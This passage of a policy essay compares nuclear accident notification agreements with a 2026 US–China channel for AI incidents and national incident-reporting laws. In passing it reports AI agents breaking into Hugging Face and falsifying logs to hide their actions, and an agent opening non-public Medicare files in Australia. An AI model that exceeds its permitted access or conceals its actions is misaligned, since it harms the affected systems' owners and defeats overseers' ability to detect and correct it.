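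The Stimson Center memo also recommends widening the 2007 agreement to cover accidents in civil nuclear programmes, holding regular reviews and joint crisis exercises, and creating permanent centres like those Washington and Moscow set up in 1987. In 2012 Pakistan proposed an agreement on early notification of nuclear emergencies, and India replied that existing multilateral arrangements covered the subject. That was a reasonable answer for reactors, which fall under the 1986 Convention, but no multilateral treaty requires a government to report a stray conventional missile.

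None of these proposals has become an agreement. The Stimson Center memo recommends better use of the existing hotlines, which seems the most realistic starting point because it requires no new text. But as far as anyone has reported, the hotlines were working in 2022, and recommending their use gives officials little reason to call with embarrassing news.

### May 2025

On 7 May 2025 India launched missile strikes on Pakistan, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. Four days of missile and drone attacks followed, the most serious fighting since the Kargil war of 1999.

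The DGMO hotline helped to end the fighting. On the afternoon of 10 May, Pakistan's DGMO called his Indian counterpart and they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Indian time, as India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced that evening. A report from the Spanish news agency EFE, carried in HotNews' *India şi Pakistanul au făcut schimb de liste cu instalaţiile nucleare* (2026), credits the United States with mediating the ceasefire, but India maintains that the two armies arranged it directly. Both accounts may be partly true, since American officials could have pressed for the call that the officers then made.

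The call shows that the hotline can work during a war, which makes a technical fault a less likely explanation for the silence of 2022. It is weaker evidence that either side would use the line to report an accident, because both armies had something to gain from a ceasefire, whereas a government that reports an accident reveals its own failure to its rival.

At the same time, rumours spread on social media that an Indian strike had hit the Kirana Hills, an area near the Sargodha air base long connected to Pakistan's nuclear programme, and caused a radiation leak. On 12 May Air Marshal A.K. Bharti of the Indian Air Force told reporters that India had not hit the hills. The IAEA then told journalists that, on the information available to it, no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked or released radiation.

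The IAEA's answer is good evidence against a large leak, because other countries would probably have detected one. It is weaker evidence against a small accident at a weapons store, because the agency inspects only some of Pakistan's civil facilities and has no access to its nuclear weapons.

Neither government appears to have mentioned the 2007 agreement during the fighting or in response to the rumours. Even if it was in force, it would have been of limited use. Pakistan had no duty to report that no accident had happened, so its silence could not disprove a rumour. India could have asked a question under Article 4, but Pakistan could have declined to answer.

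If a leak had really occurred, the agreement might not have required Pakistan to report it, because it covers accidents, and that word probably does not include damage from an enemy's missile. Pakistan would also have had a strong military reason to keep quiet, since notifying India would have revealed that India had hit a weapons store. The negotiators seem to have had peacetime in mind, when reporting an accident would not help an enemy choose its next target.

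### What February 2027 may settle

In April 2025, before the fighting, Pakistan said it reserved the right to suspend all its bilateral agreements with India. It did not suspend all of them. The two countries still exchanged their yearly lists of nuclear facilities on 1 January 2026, according to The Telegraph India's *India and Pakistan continue over 30-year practice of nuclear facility list exchange* (2026).

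India also still cites old agreements. In September 2026 it accused a Pakistani naval vessel of approaching an Indian warship at high speed in the north Arabian Sea and colliding with it. Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026) reports that India's foreign ministry accused Pakistan of breaching a 1991 agreement on military exercises, which also requires ships to stay three nautical miles apart. So bad relations alone don't make these agreements worthless to the two governments. However, a government can use the 1991 agreement to accuse the other side, while the accident agreement mostly requires it to report its own accidents.

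If India and Pakistan did extend the accident agreement in 2022, the current term ends on 20 February 2027. Neither seems to have publicly mentioned another extension, but this means little yet because Pakistan proposed the 2017 extension only weeks before the deadline. An announcement in February 2027 that refers to a term from 2022 would show that the agreement had remained in force. If they did not extend it in 2022, they would first have to agree to revive it.

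## Where the agreements spread, where they did not, and what the silence shows

Russia is a party to three of the four published accident agreements because it took over the Soviet Union's treaties. The fourth is between India and Pakistan, if it is still in force. China, Israel and North Korea have none.

### The four agreements side by side

For the French and British agreements, the table gives the trigger as a defence minister summarised it in Hansard in 1982.

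| | US–Soviet | French–Soviet | British–Soviet | India–Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 30 September 1971 | 16 July 1976 | 10 October 1977 | 21 February 2007 |
| Form | Agreement in nine articles | Identical letters between foreign ministers | Agreement in articles | Agreement in eight articles |
| Trigger | A possible detonation, or an alarm on warning systems, that could create a risk of nuclear war | Accidental release of a nuclear weapon | Accidental release of a nuclear weapon | An accident with nuclear weapons that could create a risk of harmful fallout or nuclear war |
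| Urgent link | Leaders' hotline (1963) | Leaders' hotline (1966) | Leaders' hotline (1967) | Hotlines between foreign secretaries and between DGMOs |
| Duration | Unlimited | Unclear | Unclear, but a minister still listed it in 1988 | Five years, renewable; extended in 2012 and 2017 |
| Dropped from the 1971 text | – | Unclear | Unclear | Unauthorised and unexplained incidents; unidentified objects; launch notices, which a separate 2005 agreement covers |
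| Added | Coded messages and a duty to reply, by a protocol of 1976 | Unclear | A faster link, by a separate agreement of 1987 | Fallout as a trigger; limits on passing information to other countries; withdrawal on six months' notice |

India and Pakistan chose links between officials instead of leaders. An accident notice sent between their officials could fail to reach the people who need it, as a Norwegian notice to Russia did in 1995. Norwegian scientists had told Russia's foreign ministry in advance that they would launch a research rocket, but according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), the notice never reached the defence ministry, for reasons still unknown. Russian warning systems detected the rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert. For several minutes he and his commanders considered whether to activate their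 "nuclear briefcases", the portable equipment for ordering a strike.

### Thirty-six pairs

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counts nine nuclear-armed states, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. Nine states make 36 pairs (9 × 8 ÷ 2). The table sorts these pairs by how easily the two states could go to war.

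| Group | Pairs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Published accident agreement | US–Russia, France–Russia, Britain–Russia, India–Pakistan | 4 |
| Western allies | US–Britain, US–France, Britain–France | 3 |
| North Korea and its treaty allies | North Korea–Russia, North Korea–China | 2 |
| Rivals with an obvious route to war and no agreement | US–China, China–India, US–North Korea | 3 |
| All others | For example Russia–China, China–Pakistan, US–Israel, Britain–India | 24 |

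The allied pairs are in close contact and have little need for an agreement. Most of the 24 other pairs have no quarrel that could plausibly lead to war. A few might be drawn into a conflict that began between other countries, as Britain and China could be in a war over Taiwan, so the boundary between the last two rows is a matter of judgement. On this count, four of the seven pairs with an obvious route to war have an agreement.

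No fifth agreement appears to have been published. Russia and China come closest to having one. They notify each other before launching ballistic missiles, according to Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026). Two other agreements, which also include Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, deal with troops near China's border. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the 1996 agreement provides for a yearly exchange of military data, and the 1997 agreement limits forces within 100 km of the border. These arrangements cover planned launches and ordinary troops, so they would not require either country to report a nuclear accident.

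### The gaps around China

China is absent from these agreements partly because Washington insisted on a bilateral text in 1971, a choice Sonnenfeldt linked to the fear of isolating Beijing. The American papers contain no record of anyone asking the Chinese whether they would join. The bilateral text spared Beijing an awkward refusal, but it also left China with no treaty to join when its relations with Washington improved later in the decade.

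The two governments could still have signed their own agreement, as France and the Soviet Union did. In 1998 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders, which could carry the notices.

China does not object to military transparency in general. The 1997 border agreement allows four inspections a year, which is more intrusive than anything in the 1971 or 2007 accident agreements. In 2014 China also joined the United States, Russia, France and 17 other countries in a code for unplanned naval encounters, which Russia Matters lists as non-binding. Under the code, ships should keep a safe distance and avoid simulated attacks.

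Beijing's reluctance therefore probably concerns nuclear weapons, the United States, or both. China has long had a much smaller arsenal than the United States and has protected it partly by keeping its size and whereabouts uncertain. By sending an accident notice, China would reveal one weapon's location and condition to a stronger rival. Chinese leaders may also suspect that safety arrangements would make American forces more comfortable operating close to China. These are inferences from China's position, and Beijing might explain its reluctance differently.

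Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council could communicate through nuclear risk reduction centres like those in Washington and Moscow. They also cite an earlier proposal for India, Pakistan and China to set up such centres. Pacific Forum sees poor prospects for bringing China into arms control, but argues that narrower steps to reduce risk could still help. The United States and China announced an AI incident channel in September 2026, so they may exchange notices about AI incidents before they agree to exchange notices about nuclear accidents.

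China and India have no nuclear accident agreement, although their soldiers fought on their disputed border in 2020. The main obstacle is probably India's status. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, including China but not India. If China signed an agreement about accidents involving India's nuclear weapons, it would come close to accepting those weapons. India and Pakistan each gained recognition from the other at Lahore, whereas China would grant it without needing any in return. Even so, China recommended a notification mechanism to India and Pakistan in 2022.

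The United States and North Korea face a similar difficulty, since Washington has long refused to recognise North Korea as a nuclear-weapon state.

### Why these pairs and not others

Soviet willingness explains much about the French and British agreements. The Soviet government had wanted other countries to adopt the 1971 commitments, so France and Britain had little persuading to do. But the Soviet Union had no part in the agreement between India and Pakistan, and Russia has no published accident agreement with China, its nuclear-armed neighbour, although the two countries have other arrangements.

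All four pairs had a hotline before they signed. The United States and the Soviet Union had used theirs for eight years, and France and Britain had each agreed on a hotline with Moscow about ten years before signing. India and Pakistan had a military hotline before the Lahore memorandum. A hotline may well be necessary, because a promise to notify immediately means little without one. But the gaps of eight to ten years and the US–China hotline show that having one is not sufficient.

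Having a text to copy also made agreement easier. Britain had the French agreement to study before it signed its own. *Reimagining Risk Reduction* (2025), from the Vienna disarmament research centre VCDNP, describes the US–Soviet system of risk reduction as an inspiration for India and Pakistan, and the wording they borrowed supports this. But every nuclear-armed government has been able to read the American text since 1971, so having a model explains what the later agreements contain better than it explains when governments signed them.

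Accident agreements require little of the countries that sign them, and China could have the same light terms, which makes the missing agreements harder to explain. But the political drawbacks differ from pair to pair. France gained standing from its agreement, and India and Pakistan gained recognition from theirs, while China would be giving recognition to India and information to the United States.

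The timing of the agreements fits well with periods of better relations. The United States and the Soviet Union signed theirs during the SALT negotiations, and France and Britain signed theirs during détente. India and Pakistan discussed their draft during what the Mail & Guardian called a "slow-moving peace process", which began in January 2004. But Russia and China, which got on well enough in the 1990s to reduce their border forces, published no accident agreement.

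Frightening events seem to lead to agreements mainly when relations improve afterwards. In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and later that month its warning system mistakenly reported five missile launches from the United States. In November Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that these crises strengthened support in Washington for the nuclear risk reduction centres, which two senators had already proposed. But Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not agree to expert talks on the centres until 1985, and the two governments signed the agreement in 1987.

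South Asia followed a similar course in the 1980s. Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and Akhtar and Neog (2024) write in *Through the Sands of Time* that this led Pakistan to seek a promise that India would not attack its nuclear sites. Brasstacks, a huge Indian military exercise in 1986 and 1987, renewed Pakistan's fears. The two governments signed a non-attack agreement in December 1988, after Benazir Bhutto became prime minister of Pakistan and invited her Indian counterpart, Rajiv Gandhi, to Islamabad. When an Indian missile strayed into Pakistan in 2022, however, relations were poor and no new agreement followed.

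Four agreements are too few to separate six possible causes, especially when several were present each time. The combination that fits best is a working hotline, a period of better relations, and two governments that would not lose status or valuable secrets by signing. The last condition is the hardest to check because it depends on calculations that governments rarely publish.

### Agreements that governments use every year

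Officials may go their whole careers without sending or receiving an accident notice, but two other kinds of agreement between the same rivals give them tasks every year.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on preventing incidents at sea in 1972, after years of their warships shadowing and harassing each other. Britain signed a similar agreement with the Soviet Union in 1986, and several other NATO countries did so later. The rules in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement concerning the Prevention of Incidents at Sea beyond the Territorial Sea* (1987) closely resemble those of the 1972 agreement. Ships must keep clear of each other's formations and must not aim guns or missile launchers at passing ships. An annex lists special signals for ordinary situations, including one that warns of a submarine about to surface within two miles.

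After a collision or other incident, the British and Soviet navies had to exchange information "in a timely manner" through naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals. This channel is slower than a hotline, but speed matters less once the ships have separated. Representatives had to meet within a year of signing the agreement and at least once a year after that. Both navies would normally have witnessed an incident, whereas a weapons accident inside one country may have no foreign witnesses. Neither navy therefore gained much by concealing an incident, and each could bring its own evidence to the meeting.

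Naval agreements also cover pairs of nuclear-armed states that accident agreements do not. The 2014 naval code includes four nuclear-armed states and so covers six pairs, among them the United States and China. Naval rules may be easier to accept because they concern behaviour that both sides can already see.

India and Pakistan's 1988 agreement forbids attacks on nuclear facilities and requires each country to tell the other the latitude and longitude of its facilities every 1 January, and whenever they change. The countries exchanged their first lists in 1992 and continued through the Kargil war and the crises of 2001–02 and 2019. Akhtar and Neog report that they had not missed a year up to 2024. If they have not missed one since, the January 2026 exchange was the 35th.

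Akhtar and Neog attribute the agreement's survival to its modest aims, leaders' personal support and a shared fear of attacks on nuclear sites. They warn that attempts to expand it, for example to cover large dams, could endanger what already works. The fixed date probably helps too. If India sent no list on 1 January, Pakistan would know by the next day that India had broken its promise. A missed notification under the accident agreement would be harder to notice, because Pakistan should expect to hear nothing on almost every day of the year.

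Still, a list delivered on time may be incomplete. Akhtar and Neog write only that the countries exchange the coordinates of "at least a set" of their facilities, and the agreement gives neither side a way to inspect the other's facilities. A government could therefore make every exchange on time and still hide a site.

India and Pakistan could add a yearly statement to their accident agreement, in which each reports whether it has had a qualifying accident. A government that concealed one would then have to lie in writing, which is riskier than saying nothing. The statement would come too late to prevent a war, but it would give officials a reason to ask their nuclear authorities about accidents every year.

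Regular use also keeps a link ready for emergencies. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, staff at the American and Russian risk reduction centres contact each other every two hours to test their line, and the centres exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START arms treaty. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the military link in the Pentagon was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centres to tell Russia that American forces had gone on higher alert and that this was "not directed at Russia". No treaty had planned for such a message, but officials could send it over a second link they already knew.

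Some of this practice has taken place under the accident agreements. The minister who summarised them in 1982 told MPs that the arrangements were "regularly tested". Testing whether a message will reach Moscow cannot show whether a prime minister would agree to send an embarrassing one.

### What an absence of notices can prove

No government appears to have published an accident notice sent under any of the four agreements. There may have been no qualifying accident, or a government may have sent a notice in confidence. A government may also have broken its promise to report a qualifying accident. Or accidents may have alarmed the other side without meeting an agreement's narrow criteria for notification.

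Even if every notice became public, a long silence would be weak evidence of how often accidents happen. Suppose that qualifying accidents in one pair of countries happen at random, on average once in 50 years. The chance of none in *T* years is then e^(−*T*/50), which for 50 years is e^(−1), or about 37%. With 95% confidence, 50 years without a notice would rule out only rates higher than about one accident in 17 years.

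Combining the four pairs' records strengthens the evidence, but by an uncertain amount. By October 2026 the agreements with Moscow were about 55, 50 and 49 years old, and the Indian–Pakistani one had certainly run for 15, giving 169 years of coverage in total. If each pair independently had an accident rate of one in 50 years, the chance of no accident in any of them would be only about 3%. But the three records with Moscow are not independent, because one Russian accident might require notices to Washington, Paris and London at once. In the extreme case where every qualifying accident affected all three of those pairs, their records would count as a single one of 55 years. Adding the Indian–Pakistani 15 would give 70 years, and the chance of no accident would be about 25%.

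Secrecy weakens the inference much further. The next table covers one pair over 50 years and compares two possible rates, one accident every 50 years and one every 500 years. The last column shows what someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely should believe after hearing of no notice.

| Share of qualifying accidents that lead to a public notice | Chance of hearing nothing, at one accident in 50 years | Chance of hearing nothing, at one in 500 years | Belief in the rarer rate, starting from 50% |
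|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 90% | 71% |
| One in five | 82% | 98% | 54% |
| One in ten | 90% | 99% | 52% |

If outsiders hear of only one accident in ten, 50 years of silence should barely change their minds. That share depends on how often governments send the notices they owe and how often those notices later become public. It would be one in ten if governments sent half the notices and a fifth of those became public.

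The real share is unknown, but there are reasons to think it is low. The 1977 Department of Defense paper notes that the Washington–Moscow hotline had been used "infrequently" since 1967, but doesn't list the occasions. The attached copy of the 1976 protocol, which includes the coded accident messages, is stamped as cleared for release in November 2013, 37 years after the signing. The confidentiality clause between India and Pakistan also suggests that the share is low.

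However, dramatic messages tend to become public. Armitage's 2001 message is now public, and the world learned of Gorbachev's 1986 message about the fire on the submarine K-219 within hours. A government would struggle to hide a notice about a large explosion for fifty years, but it could much more easily hide one about a ten-minute false alarm.

False alarms are also the best evidence that some incidents have qualified for notification. The Soviet alarm of September 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995 both arguably met the test in Article 3 of the 1971 agreement, which covers unidentified objects on warning systems. There is no public record of Moscow notifying Washington in either case.

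In 1983 the duty officer, Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert, so his superiors may not have learned of it in time to send a useful message. That does not explain the silence in 1995, when Yeltsin himself was involved. Moscow could have sent a message that remains secret, decided that the sighting created no real risk of war, or ignored its duty to notify. The published evidence does not show which of these happened, but it makes the absence of any event requiring notification the weakest explanation for the silence between Washington and Moscow.

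For India and Pakistan, the narrow trigger is the best-supported explanation for the lack of notifications, because the one serious accident known to outsiders involved a missile without a nuclear warhead. France and Britain have had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States or the Soviet Union, so half a century without notifications would be unsurprising even if they had always been ready to report.

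Governments may also warn each other without calling the warning a notice under the treaty, as Gorbachev may have done over K-219. A search for formal notices would miss such messages. The American and Russian hotline records from September 1983 and from 1995 would be a better place to start, because they could show whether either alarm led to any message.

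## AI incident notification between the United States and China and the states outside it, 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, although governments have not agreed on a definition. By late November neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working. The channel would link only these two governments, but people almost everywhere use AI systems built in their countries.

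### Two statements from one summit

The proposal for a US-China alert channel grew out of broader talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

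Relations over AI were poor at the time. Twelve days earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones. China denied the accusation. But both governments had seen what could go wrong with AI. In July, about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on models from the American company OpenAI.

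Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Instead, each government published its own list of results. The American list, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is dated 25 September. In the passage quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries agree to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), appeared a day later and promises a channel "for AI incidents".

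The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference matters because it concerns what the channel covers. A lawyer could argue that "super intelligence" covers only the most advanced systems, whereas "AI" also covers the software that steers a cheap drone.

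### A channel without a duty to use it

The September statements resemble the 1963 US–Soviet hotline memorandum more than the 1971 accident agreement. They would create a channel for messages but do not require either government to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline for eight years before they agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents, and France and the Soviet Union had one for ten.

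Bessent came closer to describing a duty in a November speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations, an American non-profit. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving AI. Report, an Azerbaijani news agency that cites the official text, gives a narrower version in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), in which each side would notify the other of serious incidents connected with its own models. China does not appear to have publicly endorsed either version.

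A notification duty based on a country's own models would work well for an agent that an American company runs on its own computers, but badly for the many Chinese models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can run a copy. If a criminal in Brazil used such a copy to attack a bank in New York, Beijing would probably know nothing about it.

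The formula also has no counterpart to Article 3 of the 1971 agreement, which requires a government to report unidentified objects detected by its warning systems. The victim of a computer intrusion often notices it first, without knowing whether a person or an AI agent is responsible. If each country had to report only incidents involving its own models, the victim would have to wait for the other side to report the intrusion.

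Experts have suggested different triggers for notification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. The table applies both suggestions, and Bessent's phrase from September, to five possible events.

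| Event in the other country | A possible threat to national security (Bessent) | Unauthorised access by an agent (Triolo) | Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent opens non-public files on a health portal | Unclear | Yes | Probably not |
| An agent breaks into a hospital's network and shuts it down by accident | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| An agent enters a power grid's control system but changes nothing | Probably | Yes | No |
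| A human thief copies the secret weights of a powerful model | Probably | No | Not at first |
| A trading program sets off a market crash | Unclear | No | Yes |

The third row matters most for preventing a conflict. An intruder inside a power grid looks like a state preparing for war, even if nothing has broken. A trigger based on harm would not cover such an intrusion, just as the India–Pakistan agreement probably did not cover the Indian BrahMos missile of 2022, since the missile was not nuclear. Triolo's trigger would cover the intrusion, but could also cover many trivial ones.

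It is also unclear who would answer a message. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the two countries needed designated contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. The main negotiators so far, Bessent and He, are economic officials, and the people who investigate intrusions work in other offices. A notice could fail to reach the people who need it, as Norway's notice of a rocket launch did in Moscow in 1995. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

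Earlier communication lines between the two countries have failed for political as well as practical reasons. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, relaying a South China Morning Post report, Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little.

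Suppose that in 2027 an American company's AI agent breaks into the control system of a Chinese power company while looking for data. Chinese engineers see an intrusion coming from American servers. The American company has to notice what its agent did and tell the US government. Officials in Washington have to decide whether the event is serious enough to report and, if it is, send a message to the right office in Beijing. That office has to pass the message to the engineers' superiors before they decide how to respond. Notification under the 1971 agreement involved fewer steps because the government that had to give notice also owned the weapon.

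The final message would still have some value, because a company cannot assure another country on its government's behalf that an attack is not underway. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, writes that it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would now assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

### What the November meeting settled

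Both September texts promised another exchange, which the White House expected "by November" and China "in November". Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

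The Korea Times had suggested in September that "the next exchange" meant this meeting. If so, the round took place on time. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session on AI.

The clearest result concerned weapons. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he limited this to "major" military operations, so the scope of the promise is uncertain. A rule about who decides on an attack is useful, but it does not commit either country to tell the other about an accident.

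Neither government appears to have announced a definition, contact point or starting date for the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The leaders still kept talking and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The nuclear agreements came in periods of better relations, so the two governments may have little time to turn the September promise into a written agreement.

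The two militaries are working on their own communication line. They agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, and a working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Officials would need to know in advance whether to report an incident caused by an AI system on a warship over the military line or the AI incident channel. India and Pakistan named two hotlines in their 2007 agreement without making clear which to use first.

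### Australia hears after 84 days

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August. The Australian government received notice on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

OpenAI discovered what had happened in August, so at least 44 of those days, from 18 June to 1 August, passed before it knew. Notice came 10 to 40 days after the discovery, depending on the date in August. A notification duty could have shortened only that second period. To shorten the first, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents better, or Australia would have had to monitor its portal better.

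A US–China channel would not have helped Australia directly. Even if it had been open in June, the American government could not have reported an event that OpenAI had not yet found. In August, it would have had no duty to tell Australia, because the channel would have linked it only to China. It would have been unlikely to tell China either, since nothing had happened to China.

Australia could have benefited indirectly. Triolo argues that both governments would first need to require major AI companies at home to report serious incidents. With such a rule, Washington might have learned of the access in August and told its ally. Australia would then have depended on American goodwill, as Norway depended on Moscow's after the *Komsomolets* sank. If the agent had been Chinese, Australia would have had less reason to expect notification.

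The case also weakens Sonnenfeldt's 1972 argument that agreements of this kind belong between possible enemies rather than allies. Australia needed to know about the incident so that it could find out which files the agent had opened, close the gap and warn anyone affected, even though it was unlikely to suspect the United States of attacking Medicare. A similar need lay behind the 1986 Convention on nuclear accidents, which does not distinguish between friendly and hostile neighbours.

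Governments therefore have two reasons to want to be told about an AI incident. A rival wants to know quickly that it is not under attack. A state whose systems an AI agent has entered, whether or not it is a rival, needs enough detail to repair the damage, and that detail may still be useful days later. The US–China channel seems meant mainly for the first purpose, although Bessent's phrase "serious incidents" could cover both.

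### What already links other governments

Most existing legal duties to report AI incidents require companies to notify their regulators. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An accompanying voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines that start when the developer learns its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for certain other serious harms.

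If the portal had been in France, the access might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI would then have had to report it to the AI Office within five days of discovering it, while Australia waited at least ten days. But the Act does not require the AI Office to pass such reports to governments outside the EU.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow and covers certain deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Reading files on a health portal would probably not qualify. The Hugging Face attack comes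 closer, because the agents falsified logs to hide what they were doing, but a lawyer could argue either way. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline.

Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. That duty falls on the organisation that suffers the incident, not on the developer whose AI caused it, so Beijing would learn more about attacks on China than about incidents that Chinese AI agents cause abroad.

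Governments have few arrangements for reporting AI incidents to each other, and nearly all are voluntary. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a framework for reporting AI incidents. It lists 29 kinds of information that a report can contain, such as the harm, the system involved and the place. The framework gives countries a shared format but does not oblige them to send reports to anyone. China is not an OECD member, so the framework would need wider backing before Beijing used it.

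Ten members, including Australia, Britain, France, the EU and the United States, launched an international network of government AI safety institutes in November 2024. The network mainly works on how to test advanced models. The institutes' staff know each other and understand the technology, so they could be good contact points. However, the network was not set up as an emergency service, and China was not a founding member.

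Britain and France have some contact with China on AI. China, the United States, France and Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration at the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and British and Chinese officials have since discussed AI directly. France and China issued a joint declaration on AI when Xi visited Paris in May 2024. None of these contacts seems to have produced a promise to report AI incidents.

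| Arrangement | Who informs whom | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers inform the AI Office | Legal duty; the detailed deadlines are in a voluntary code |
| California law | Developers inform a state emergency office | Legal duty |
| New York law | Developers inform the state government | Legal duty from January 2027 |
| OECD framework | Gives countries a common format, with no fixed recipient | Voluntary |
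| Network of AI safety institutes | Institutes exchange methods and results | Voluntary |
| French and British contacts with China | Officials discuss AI risks in general | Political statements and talks |
| US–China channel | Each government can warn the other | Agreed in principle, with no published duty |

The table lists no legal duty for one government to tell another about an AI incident. Older cybersecurity agreements may cover some cases, but nothing in the table would have required the United States to tell Australia about the Medicare files. States that want such a duty could sign bilateral agreements modeled on a US–China one, write a convention with a central hub, or join a US–China agreement if the two governments open it to others.

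### Copying the agreement pair by pair

France, Britain, India and Pakistan took this route of agreements between pairs of states. Its drawback is the number of agreements needed. Connecting every pair among ten states would take 45 links (10 × 9 ÷ 2). With a hub, a central body that receives notices from every member and passes them on, ten states would need only ten links.

However, not every pair matters equally. The Straits Times describes the United States and China as the makers of the world's most powerful models. If the other eight states wanted agreements only with those two, they would need 16 links, and the US–China link would make 17. Similarly, only seven of the 36 nuclear pairs had an obvious route to war. The number of AI links needed would rise above 17 as other countries built powerful agents, or as companies ran American and Chinese models from data centres elsewhere.

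Separate agreements let each pair of states choose which incidents require notification. China and India might want to hear about any AI agent found in military networks, while Australia and the United States might care more about personal data. But useful words can be lost when states adapt an earlier agreement. India and Pakistan dropped "unauthorised" and "unexplained" from their 2007 text, and an AI agreement that covered only "accidents" could leave out an incident in which an agent followed a rogue employee's instructions.

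Confidentiality is simplest between two governments, because each knows who has received its notice. An AI version of the India–Pakistan confidentiality clause would need an exception for information that others need to defend their computers. If an American AI agent entered Australia's portal through a fault in widely used software, Australia would want to warn New Zealand about the fault, even if it kept the company's name confidential.

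Fixed terms would become more of a nuisance as the number of agreements grew. Seventeen five-year agreements would need three or four renewals a year on average, and 45 would need nine. India and Pakistan had only one accident agreement to renew, and outsiders still cannot tell whether they renewed it in 2022. Regular revision makes sense because AI changes so fast, but a government can promise to review a text every two years without giving it an expiry date.

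Exercises would multiply too. With one exercise a year for each of the 17 links, the United States and China would each take part in nine. This might be manageable for a short test message and a discussion of an invented case, but it would be too much for anything that required ministers.

The nuclear record also suggests that such agreements take time to spread. France signed one five years after the United States did, and India and Pakistan signed theirs 36 years after. Governments could move faster now because they have several texts to work from, but the political obstacles would differ for each pair of countries.

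### A convention with a hub

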